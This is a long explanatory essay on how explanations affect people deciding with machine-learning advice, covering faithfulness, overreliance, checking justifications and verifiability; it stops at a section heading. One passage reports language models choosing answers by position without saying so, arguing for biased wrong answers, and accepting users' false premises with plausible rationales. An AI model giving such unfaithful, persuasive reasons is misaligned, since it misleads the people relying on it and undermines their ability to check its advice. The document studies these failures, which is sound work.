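# Explanations that help people decide with machine-learning advice

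## What an explanation is for when a person has the last word

A decision aid is a computer system that recommends an answer to a case and leaves the decision to a person. Researchers have studied such aids for treating sepsis, deciding on pretrial detention, lending money and detecting fraud. Most of these aids now use machine learning, in which a program learns from many past cases how to classify new ones. The resulting model is usually too complex for anyone to read, so designers add an explanation to the recommendation, such as a list of the symptoms that counted most, a highlighted sentence or a paragraph of reasons. Explainable AI, the field that develops these explanations, also serves engineers who debug a model before release and organisations that are legally required to explain their decisions. Someone deciding a single case instead needs to know whether the advice on that case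 is right.

In AI-advised decision making, as Fok and Weld (2023) define it in *In Search of Verifiability*, a model receives one case and makes a recommendation, with or without an explanation. A person then makes the final decision, using the case, the recommendation and any explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. The screen shows the prediction beside three items from the patient's record. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor reads the list and decides whether to believe the prediction.

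### What each side has to go on

Suppose a doctor knows from meeting a patient that the headache began after a fall from a bicycle, but nobody entered the fall in the record. The fall is then private knowledge, meaning information relevant to the case that the person has and the model lacks. (*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses the term information asymmetry.) The model, however, has learned patterns from more patients than any one doctor will see.

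Pairing a person with a machine-learning model does not by itself improve decisions. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) relays the advice to look first for a concrete source of advantage, such as different information, different objectives or a different model of the world. A doctor who knew only the three lines on the screen would probably have little to add.

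One use of an explanation is to show people where their private knowledge applies. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient had a fall, but the model has no record of it. If the doctor sees only the prediction "flu", they may never connect it with the fall. An explanation showing that the headache counted towards flu lets the doctor discount that evidence, and they may then suspect concussion, a diagnosis that neither the doctor nor the model started with. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats this exchange of information as the difference between working together and merely relying on a system, and notes that the joint answer can differ from what either would have given alone.

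### Reasons behind the advice and reasons for it

An explanation, in the broad sense, is anything that accompanies a recommendation to tell the person why the model made it or why the person should believe it. A justification is a narrower kind of explanation that gives reasons why the recommendation is right. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), it need not describe how the system reached its decision.

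Both programs and people can give good advice through a process that contains no justification for it. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections, had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under eight years old. MYCIN could print the rule, and the rule had produced the advice. But a physician deciding whether to follow the advice needs to know that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an article first published in 1983, pointed out that this causal chain appeared nowhere in the program. The experts who wrote the rules had left it out because it stays the same from patient to patient. When he asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not, or pieced an argument together slowly and tentatively.

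A justification rests on premises, which are claims about the case or the world, such as "the patient is six" or "tetracycline settles in growing bone". A premise can be false, as the first would be if a clerk mistyped the age. It can also be true but irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. A model can exploit that correlation, but the number isn't a reason to think a patient is ill.

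Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that other researchers had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. They argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short of the whole model loses something. The flu list is faithful to the extent that sneezing raised the model's score, and it is plausible if doctors find sneezing a good reason, whether or not it raised the score.

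An explanation that doesn't reflect how a model works can either harm or help the person deciding. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with convincing reasons, and assumes those reasons are the model's own. If they are not, this may be the worst outcome, because the judge's belief has legal consequences. But they also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would decide better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

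So an unfaithful explanation can help someone decide. Fok and Weld go further and argue that, for one isolated decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the person verify the recommendation without solving the case from the start. This seems right when the explanation gives support that the person can check, but less convincing when the person wants to reject advice because the model used a bad consideration. If the list is unfaithful, the model may not have used the bad item on it, and may have used the identification number even when nothing on the list looks suspicious.

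### Accepting, rejecting and being right

A doctor overrelies on a model by accepting a wrong prediction of flu and underrelies on it by rejecting a correct one. The distinction goes back to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology of automation use, which treated misuse and disuse as opposite failures, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Both terms describe what people do, not how much they say they trust the system.

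A person can avoid accepting wrong recommendations by rejecting everything, or avoid rejecting right ones by accepting everything. It is harder to discriminate, which means to accept right recommendations more often than wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, cites a definition of appropriate reliance that requires both having this ability and acting on it. In an invented example, a model is right about whether a patient has flu in 80 cases out of 100, and a doctor working alone would be right in 70.

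| How the doctor uses the advice | Accepts, of 80 right recommendations | Accepts, of 20 wrong recommendations | Correct decisions in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Accepts nine in ten, right or wrong | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Accepts selectively | 72 | 5 | 87 |

All three doctors beat the 70 cases they would get right alone, but only the selective one also beats the model. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a model together decide better than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* expresses this as a requirement that the team's loss, or measure of error, L_HAI, be smaller than both the human's loss, L_H, and the system's loss, L_AI. In the table's last row, the team errs on 13% of cases, the model alone on 20% and the doctor alone on 30%.

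Rejecting a wrong answer is enough to identify the right one only when there are two possible answers. When there are more, the person must still find the right one, and a corrective override is a rejection that ends in a correct decision. Fok and Weld imagine a model that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people tell perfectly when it is right. Avery, who gets 80% right alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with the model's help, and Blake, who gets 50% alone, reaches 55%. Both improve even though the model is usually wrong. Since neither ever misjudges whether the model is right, the gap between them comes entirely from how often each finds the right answer after rejecting the model's.

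Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcome, as these definitions do. Two identical loan applications may get the same recommendation, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, a lender who followed the advice both times relied well once and badly once, though nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether people accept advice when the model can be expected to outperform them. Their objection is strong against blaming someone for a single decision but weaker against counting outcomes over many cases. With many cases, we can still see whether people tell good advice from bad, as long as we don't expect a perfect score on a task that involves chance.

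### The common kinds of explanation

Feature importance gives each item in the record a weight for or against the recommendation, as the flu list does. Highlighting marks the words in a text or the regions of an image that most influenced the model. Explanation by similar examples shows past cases alongside the current one, such as three earlier patients with the same symptoms and their eventual diagnoses. A counterfactual is a change to the case that would have changed the recommendation. For example, the model would not have predicted flu if the patient had not had a headache. A written rationale is prose that argues for the recommendation. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer.

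An explanation in any form may answer a question that the person did not have. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed over 250 social science publications on explanation, stresses that people usually ask why something is so rather than some alternative they expected. An explanation that cites sneezing is little help to a doctor deciding between flu and a cold, because sneezing fits both.

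### From printed rules to fluent prose

Programs have explained their advice for about fifty years. The first published description of MYCIN, in 1973, included a command that displayed the rule in use, translated into English. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the project's members, the command began as a debugging tool. By 1975 the commands WHY and HOW had replaced it. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. The program lists three findings it already has about the organism, then the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. The physician types HOW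 to ask where one of the findings came from, and gets the reply "You said so", with the number of the question. A physician could thus trace a premise back to a rule or to an answer he had typed. The text was also close to faithful by construction, since the program translated it from the rules it was running.

Classifiers that learn from data have no such rules to print, and in the 2010s researchers turned to estimating which inputs had mattered. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of a case (for a text, by deleting words at random) and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a simple model with a handful of weighted features to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the classifier,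 π the weighting by closeness, L the mismatch between g and f in that neighbourhood, and Ω the complexity of g. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The words that drove one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

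Language models have made explanations easy to produce, because they write prose on request. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts work on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long superseded, in which researchers arranged the prompts so that the correct option was always in the same place. The models often chose by position but never mentioned it in their written reasoning, and when a bias pointed to a wrong answer, they produced detailed arguments for that answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, adds that models frequently accept a user's false premise even when they have the correct information, and give a plausible rationale for doing so. Current models may do these things less often. Still, MYCIN could print only the rules it had, whereas a language model can argue well for either flu or a cold, so the quality of its explanation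 is weak evidence for the diagnosis.

### Two expectations about what reasons do

All this work rests on the hope that a person who sees the reasons can catch the errors. Gorry, whose group at M.I.T. was building a program for kidney disease, wrote in 1973 that the program must identify its steps and its facts so that the expert can correct them. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* credits his essay with great influence on MYCIN. Ribeiro and colleagues expected much the same of feature weights, because people usually know something about the field already and can use it to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it.

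Reasons may instead persuade people whether or not the advice is right. MYCIN's developers counted persuasion among their aims. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists it as one of five purposes of explanation, alongside understanding, debugging, education and acceptance, and defends it on the ground that physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on advice and must sometimes be persuaded that it is appropriate. That is reasonable when the advice is good. But *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* observes that if a system's goal is to generate trust and the person's goal is to understand, a less likely but more convincing explanation may serve the system better. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) therefore calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) warns that reasoning traces can also foster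 blind trust in readers who miss the errors in them.

If reasons expose errors, people who see them should accept fewer wrong recommendations and about as many right ones, whereas if reasons merely persuade, people should accept more of both. Overall accuracy cannot distinguish these effects when the model is usually right. In the table above, a doctor who goes from accepting nine recommendations in ten to accepting all of them makes 80 correct decisions instead of 74, but also accepts every one of the model's mistakes.

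## Checking a justification for false premises and irrelevant reasons

To find a mistake by reading the reasons for a recommendation, a person has to take the reasons apart and test them one at a time. The steps go in this order:

1. Split the justification into claims about the case, general rules, and the step that leads from these to the recommendation.
2. Check the claims against the record and against private knowledge.
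3. Ask whether each reason bears on the decision at hand.
4. Ask what the justification leaves out.
5. Decide how far to trust the recommendation, given whatever turned up.

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a drug-choice case that illustrates the steps. The experiment paired medical students with GPT-4o, a language model that newer ones have overtaken. The model's explanations helped the students when its advice was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

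The patient is a 68-year-old man who had a heart attack five years ago. He takes perindopril, metoprolol and aspirin and has no chest pain. His blood test shows total cholesterol of 5.0 mmol/L, LDL cholesterol (the kind that clogs arteries) of 2.9, HDL cholesterol of 0.9, and triglycerides, another blood fat, of 5.9. The student must pick the preferred lipid-lowering drug from ezetimibe, atorvastatin, colestipol, rosuvastatin and fenofibrate. Atorvastatin and rosuvastatin are statins, which mainly lower LDL cholesterol, while fenofibrate mainly lowers triglycerides. The model gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being right and fenofibrate 30%, then gave its reasons in a paragraph. The steps below show how to check that paragraph, but they don't establish which drug is right.

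### Splitting the argument into claims

| Claim in the explanation | Kind of claim | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| LDL cholesterol is 2.9, slightly above a target of under 1.8 | About the case, with a rule (the target) inside it | Blood test, guideline |
| Triglycerides are 5.9, far above a limit of 1.7 | About the case, with a rule inside it | Blood test, guideline |
| The patient is on standard medication | About the case | List of drugs |
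| His heart attack and triglycerides put him at very high risk | General rule applied to the case | Guideline |
| Atorvastatin lowers LDL strongly and triglycerides somewhat | General rule | Pharmacology |
| Fenofibrate is particularly effective against severely raised triglycerides, less so against LDL | General rule | Pharmacology |
| If a very high-risk patient's LDL is above target, statins come first | General rule that makes the choice | Guideline and its exceptions |

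The first six claims could all be used in an argument for fenofibrate. Only the claim in the last row is a reason to choose one drug over the other. Without it, the paragraph describes a patient with severely raised triglycerides and a drug that works particularly well against them. A physician with little time should therefore check the last row first, although the laboratory values are easier to check.

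People who study argument distinguish three ways to attack one. John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* (1987) describes two of them. A rebutting attack gives a reason for a different conclusion. An undercutting attack gives a reason to think that the evidence, though true, doesn't support the conclusion in this instance. For example, an object that looks red is probably red, but learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes that reason without giving any reason to think the object is white. Henry Prakken's *An Abstract Framework for Argumentation with Structured Arguments* (2010) adds undermining, which attacks a premise. In the drug case, a typing error in the LDL value would undermine the argument, and an exception to the statins-first rule for patients with very high triglycerides would undercut it. A separate danger that only fenofibrate addresses would rebut the conclusion.

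Only the rebuttal favours another drug. A physician who finds a false premise or a faulty inference learns that this argument for atorvastatin fails, but atorvastatin may still be right for some other reason.

### Testing the claims

The laboratory values in the explanation match the record, but two of its descriptions are misleading. An LDL of 2.9 is about 60% above the target of 1.8, not "slightly" above it. Calling the medication "standard" is at best incomplete, because physicians normally prescribe a statin after a heart attack and the list of drugs contains nothing that lowers cholesterol.

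Neither error counts against atorvastatin, because the argument for starting a statin is stronger if the patient's LDL is well above target and they have never taken one. So a person who finds a false claim has to replace it with the true one and check whether the recommendation still follows.

The physician's private knowledge can reverse the result. The physician may remember that the patient did take a statin and stopped because of muscle pain. The patient may have eaten breakfast before the blood test, which raises triglycerides. The physician may also know that the usual formula for estimating LDL from the other values becomes unreliable when triglycerides exceed about 4.5 mmol/L, and want to know whether the laboratory measured LDL directly. The model had no access to any of this, and nothing in its paragraph would prompt the physician to ask about it.

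People can miss a false premise even when the whole answer depends on it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT in June 2024 while thinking aloud. One question asked how many grains of rice lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles from square to square. ChatGPT's answer used the wrong board size. One participant judged the answer correct, then looked at the sources and found the error. Overall, participants answered correctly in 11 instances where ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of those they had checked sources.

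The easiest test is to check whether the justification contradicts itself, which requires no sources. In an experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from an invented model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, which the participants didn't know. The researchers had prompted GPT-4o to argue for both the right and the wrong answer to each of 12 questions, and had then read all 24 explanations for contradictions. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. One explanation first said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half.

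Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% of the time when it contained a contradiction, and about 73% of the time when there was no explanation. Contradictions did make people more wary, but participants still accepted most of these wrong answers, only slightly less often than with no explanation. When explanations came without sources, participants rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

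These figures need some caution. The researchers didn't assign contradictions at random, so the three questions where they occurred may have differed from the rest in other ways. Finding no contradictions in 12 explanations of right answers is also compatible with a true rate of one in five. A model instructed to defend a wrong answer may contradict itself more often than one that answers wrongly without such an instruction, although Kim and colleagues found the resulting texts similar to ordinary replies.

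### Asking whether a reason bears on this choice

A reason may be true and still not support the recommendation. One way to check is to see whether it fits a rival recommendation equally well. According to the explanation, atorvastatin is a potent statin and a first-line drug for patients with heart disease, but so is rosuvastatin, which was also on the list. The model gave rosuvastatin no probability and gave no reason for passing over it. Khanna and colleagues drew their cases from an examination bank in which each question has a single correct option, so a reason that fits two options cannot decide between them. This should make a student sitting the examination suspicious, though a physician who regards the two statins as interchangeable can ignore it.

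Unlike the other reasons, the 70% doesn't describe the patient's blood or heart, and it supports atorvastatin only if the model's percentages are reliable. Douglas Walton catalogued everyday patterns of argument and listed critical questions for each. His questions for an appeal to expert opinion include whether the source is an expert in the field, whether other experts agree and whether the opinion rests on evidence. The corresponding question for the 70% is how often the model's advice has been right when it gave that figure.

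Feature weights and highlighted words contain no sentences to test, so the person must judge from what the display marks. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) distinguishes two things people can judge, relevance (whether the model used the right information) and mechanism (whether the link between that information and the output is valid). LDL cholesterol is relevant to the choice of a heart drug, but a model that treated high LDL as a reason not to prescribe a statin would have the mechanism backwards.

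People judge whether a premise is false or a reason is irrelevant by what they already believe, and they may be wrong. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* gives the example of a model that detects fake reviews and highlights the word "Chicago". Most readers would dismiss the word as irrelevant, but it can reflect a real pattern that people hadn't noticed.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) recorded how people make these judgements in their study *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. The 26 participants either used a census profile to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 or used an online biography to guess someone's profession. Each participant first decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with a model's predictions, 6 of which were wrong. Half the predictions came with feature weights from LIME, and the other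 half came with the two most similar past cases, along with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

Participants overrode the model for three reasons. Some had a strong opinion about the answer itself. For example, one participant knew that truck drivers on hard routes earn well and ignored the prediction. Others objected to the explanation, for example because it gave age too little weight. Others saw signs that the case was beyond the model's ability, most often that it had been wrong on both similar cases. The table shows how often participants ended with the right answer, with the two tasks combined.

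| Situation | Right with feature weights | Right with similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong, participant right alone | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Advice wrong, participant wrong alone | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| Advice right, participant right alone | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
| Advice right, participant wrong alone | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |

When the model was wrong, people shown feature weights switched from their own correct answer to the model's more often than not. Overall accuracy on the income task was 60.6% with feature weights, 61.1% alone and 71.1% with similar cases. On the biography task, it was 64.4%, 60.0% and 71.2%, respectively. Weights seem hard to judge even for people who know what they are, since most participants had experience with machine learning. Chen, Liao and colleagues treat the numbers as exploratory because there were only 26 participants. The recorded reasoning is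 the stronger part of the study because it shows that people used similar cases to test the prediction, whereas they mostly just agreed or disagreed with the weights.

### Looking for what is missing

The explanation in the drug case covers triglycerides only as another heart risk. Very high triglycerides can also cause acute pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas, and many physicians start treating that risk in its own right somewhere above 5.6 mmol/L. This patient's level is slightly higher, at 5.9. A physician who thinks of pancreatitis has a rebuttal, because the risk is a reason to start with fenofibrate whatever the patient's LDL. They may also be able to undercut the statins-first rule, if the guideline behind it makes an exception for such patients. Checking the seven claims in the table would not have revealed this, because all seven could be true.

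An omission is easier to find when the explanation shows what the model used. One participant in the biography task saw that the model had used the word "university" but not the "adjunct" in "adjunct clinical lecturer", and concluded that the person wasn't a professor by profession.

Physicians think of pancreatitis because they learned about it in training, but it is much harder to think of a cue that no one would use on purpose. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted such cues in images to see whether explanations would reveal them. In one set of hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image of a child before puberty, so that a model estimating bone age could learn to use the tag. In other sets, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model depended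 on the cue, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes and counted how many moved to the class associated with the cue. They kept models that switched more than 85% of the time and compared them with sound models that switched less than 10% of the time.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They warned one group that the model might rely on such cues and did not warn the other. The table gives the median ratings for a model that relied on a planted cue.

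| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map of influential pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Test of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, explanations moved people's ratings of the bad model only from approval to the middle of the scale. People who saw influential training images doubted the sound model too, giving it a 3. Only the concept test led people to reject the bad model, and only in the group that had been warned. That test measures how much a model depends on a concept that someone names beforehand, such as "hospital tag", so it works for someone who already suspects the tag.

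Adebayo and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which heat maps tended to mark the tag even when the model was sound and did not use it. A reader who trusted such a map would reject good advice in the mistaken belief that it relied on the tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict. It proposes a way to score how well any type of explanation method finds cues that nobody has named in advance, and argues that some methods may be effective. This claim is about how much information the explanations contain. A person could still look at an informative explanation and see nothing wrong, as many of Kim and colleagues' participants did with the population of Brazil.

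*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how clinicians judged single patients, whereas participants in the dog-breed study judged a whole model. It used models with a deliberate systematic bias. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Two descriptions came without a model's prediction, to set a baseline (HealthDay, 2023). According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone, in 13 American states between April 2022 and January 2023.

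Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline with a standard model and its explanations. With a biased model it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. This is the best evidence here that working clinicians don't catch an irrelevant cue by looking at an explanation. But the explanations were image-based, and a marked region of an image contains no claim that a clinician could look up. The clinician has to guess what about the region mattered. The study is weaker evidence about written reasons, because they contain claims that can be checked and found false.

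### What a flaw proves

How much a flaw in a justification should lower someone's trust depends on how often justifications for right advice are flawed too. Suppose a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and a visible flaw appears in half of its justifications for wrong advice and a tenth of those for right advice. Then 100 of the 200 wrong recommendations and 80 of the 800 right ones have flawed justifications. The advice is right with probability 80/180, or about 0.44, when the justification has a visible flaw, and 720/820, or about 0.88, when it doesn't.

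Suppose that a person who is right 70% of the time alone accepts the advice whenever its justification has no flaw, and otherwise decides alone. They get 720 cases right by accepting the advice and 126 of the 180 cases they decide alone. They are therefore right 84.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the model and 70% for the person without advice.

If flaws are equally common in right and wrong advice, the same policy is less accurate than accepting everything. With a rate of 30% for each, the person accepts 700 recommendations, of which 560 are right, and decides 300 cases alone, getting 210 right. The total is 77%, compared with 80% for accepting everything. The flaws the person found were real, but they were unrelated to whether the advice was right. Khanna and colleagues assume something close to this in their theory of language models, where the expected quality of an explanation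 is the same for right and wrong advice.

The general rule is to override when the person's own accuracy on flawed cases is higher than the chance that the flawed advice is right. In terms of odds,

odds that the advice is right after a flaw = odds before × (rate of flaws in right advice ÷ rate of flaws in wrong advice).

In the first example, this gives odds of 4 × (0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.8, which is the same as the probability of 0.44. A person who is 70% accurate does better by overriding flawed advice only if flaws are at least 1.7 times as common in wrong advice as in right advice. The model's accuracy matters just as much. If the model is right 95% of the time and the flaw rates stay at 50% and 10%, flawed advice is still right 79% of the time, so the same person should generally follow it.

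All this rests on several assumptions:

- The person sees every visible flaw and never imagines one. If they notice only half, in right and wrong advice alike, the result drops from 84.6% to 82.3%.
- They are as accurate on flawed cases as on others. This is doubtful, since a case that trips up the model may be hard for people as well. If their accuracy on flawed cases is only 44%, the gain disappears.
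- They decide those cases as they would have done without the advice, which is difficult after reading an argument for it.
- All errors cost the same, and checking costs nothing.

Flaws also differ in how often they occur in good and bad advice. Writing "slightly above" for a value that is 60% too high may be about as common in good advice as in bad, but a contradiction between the figures and the conclusion is probably more common in bad advice. Anyone who wants to use flaws as a warning needs counts of each kind from the model in question, on cases with known answers. Kim and colleagues found such counts, three in 12 and none in 12, but from far too few explanations to use in the formula.

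### Wrong advice with credible reasons

In the first example, the justifications for 100 of the 200 wrong recommendations have no visible flaw, and the person accepts all 100. In these cases the premises are true and the reasons are relevant, but the conclusion is wrong, usually because something outside the argument outweighs those reasons. If fenofibrate is the right drug, the explanation for atorvastatin is nearly such a case. Its figures and pharmacology are correct, and its only error is in the rule about what comes first.

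The person has to build the best argument for another answer and compare the two, because rereading the first argument more carefully won't help much here. This takes knowledge of the subject and may take as long as solving the case from the start. Participants in the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues seldom managed it with feature weights. When both they and the model had been wrong, they found the right answer in only 3 of 47 cases. On the income task, participants gave up their own right answer for the model's wrong one eight times. In five of these cases they admitted that they had no strong opinion and deferred to the model, and in the other three they found the explanation agreeable after looking at only some of the features. One reason to expect this, which Fok and Weld give, is that an explanation that matches a person's intuitions can feed confirmation bias.

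### Right advice with bad reasons

When advice is right but its justification is flawed, people may reject both. Chen, Liao and colleagues found that when the explanation showed feature weights, participants in six of 95 cases had been right on their own, received right advice and still ended up wrong. Most had objected to a detail of the explanation, such as the exact weight of one feature. The loss was small, but the explanation caused it, and nothing comparable happened when the explanation showed similar cases instead.

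Perhaps more often, people excuse the bad reason. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, cite an earlier finding that when a decision is correct but its explanation is flawed, most people try to reconcile the two rather than doubt the decision. This habit leads people to accept wrong answers as well as right ones, because they don't know which kind they have been given. On the biography task, participants gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one ten times. In four of those cases, they followed the model even though they had disagreed with its explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless.

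A bad reason is stronger evidence against the advice when the explanation is faithful. If a bone-age model actually relied on the hospital tag, its estimate for this child has no support from the X-ray, even if the estimate is correct. But if a language model wrote its reasons to suit an answer it had reached in some other way, a bad reason may show only that it wrote a poor defence.

A person who finds a bad reason should set it aside and check whether the remaining reasons support the advice. In the drug case, correcting "slightly above" makes the argument for a statin stronger, so the physician can keep atorvastatin while rejecting the sentence. If the only remaining support is the model's record, the physician should compare the model's accuracy when its advice has this kind of flaw with their own accuracy on such patients.

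## Judging whether a task allows the advice to be checked

A physician who checks every reason given for atorvastatin may still not know which drug is right. Other tasks allow a check that settles the matter in seconds. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only where such a check exists. On their view, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation without solving the case from the start. Their argument has five steps:

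1. A person and a model together can outperform both only if the person accepts right recommendations more often than wrong ones.
2. The model's overall accuracy doesn't help with this, because it is the same number for every case. The person needs evidence about the case at hand.
3. An explanation provides that evidence if it allows verification.
4. An account of how the model reached its answer rarely allows verification, because a model can have a credible reason for a wrong answer and a bad reason for a right one.
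5. For most of the tasks that researchers have studied, no explanation of any kind would allow it.

### Finding an answer and checking one

Suppose a model says that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the model or solve the maze. If the model draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. Checking takes longer for longer routes, but solving the maze may mean trying every passage. The person accepts the routes that pass and solves only the remaining mazes, so together they can do better than either would alone, even if the model is less accurate than the person.

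Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, for which computer scientists know no fast way to find a solution but can quickly check a proposed one, called a certificate. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Finding a colouring may take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one takes a single look at each line. (Mazes are easy for computers, so the comparison is only about the gap between finding and checking.)

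An explanation may let a person check one answer but not the opposite one. In a maze, a legal route proves that a route exists, but a line that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Sometimes a designer can fix this by using a different kind of explanation for each answer. To support "no route", the model could trace an unbroken wall that separates the entrance from the exit, which is as easy to follow as a route. But for the colouring problem, nobody knows a short proof of "no" that works for every network.

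A small change to the question can also stop a person from checking the advice. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to name the exit with the shortest route. A single drawn route is then little evidence that the answer is right. They conjecture that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help. The person could then compare their lengths, but would still have to trust that each route drawn is the shortest to its exit.

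With text, too, the same form of explanation can let a person check the answer in one task but not in another. Suppose someone asks where Einstein was born, and the model answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The person can check the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose the model classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. The person can find this out only by reading the whole review, which means doing the task themselves.

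Similarly, the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis showed that a group of people solving a mathematical problem needs only one member with the right answer, as long as that member can demonstrate it. The others must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and that member must have the time and motivation to show them. Fok and Weld note that questions such as whether to approve a loan may have no answer that anyone could demonstrate this way.

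### The evidence from 29 comparisons

To support their thesis, Fok and Weld list 29 study-task combinations from 25 papers and mark whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the person and model achieved complementary performance.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Complementary performance | None | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (5 rows) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No (24 rows) | 0 | 21 | 3 |

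In the three unclear rows, two of which come from Bansal and colleagues (2021), the person and model together outperformed either alone, but they also did so when people saw only recommendations and confidence scores. The five successes came on a trivia quiz, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations.

The split is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and they could have decided some cases differently. Parrish and colleagues and Bowman and colleagues both had people answer multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of written reasons. Fok and Weld classified the reasons as checkable in Bowman and colleagues' study, where they were interactive, but as uncheckable in Parrish and colleagues' study. That may be correct, but someone who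 didn't know the results might have classified both the same way.

The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways. Feature importance was the explanation in 18 of the 24 uncheckable rows and none of the five checkable ones. Many of the uncheckable tasks were predictions about people, such as who would reoffend, while the five successes all had definite answers. We can't tell from the table which of these differences mattered.

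One result from the previous section doesn't fit a strict reading of the thesis. In the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, participants who saw two similar past cases were more accurate than they had been alone, and more accurate than the model, which was right in 62.5% of cases. Similar cases can give people reason to doubt a prediction, but they don't prove it right or wrong. Fok and Weld cite this study as an example of explanations revealing a model's errors, but don't include it in their table.

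They could reply that verification is a matter of degree. They do describe it as a spectrum, and suggest that a route drawn for 90% of the way would probably still help. But if every explanation that helps counts as having allowed some verification, no result could contradict the thesis. To make it testable, a designer should measure how long people take to solve a case and how long they take to judge a recommendation with the explanation, and predict the benefit before running the trial. The thesis has good support as a guide to where large gains are likely, but the word "only" is too strong.

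### Whether people bother to check

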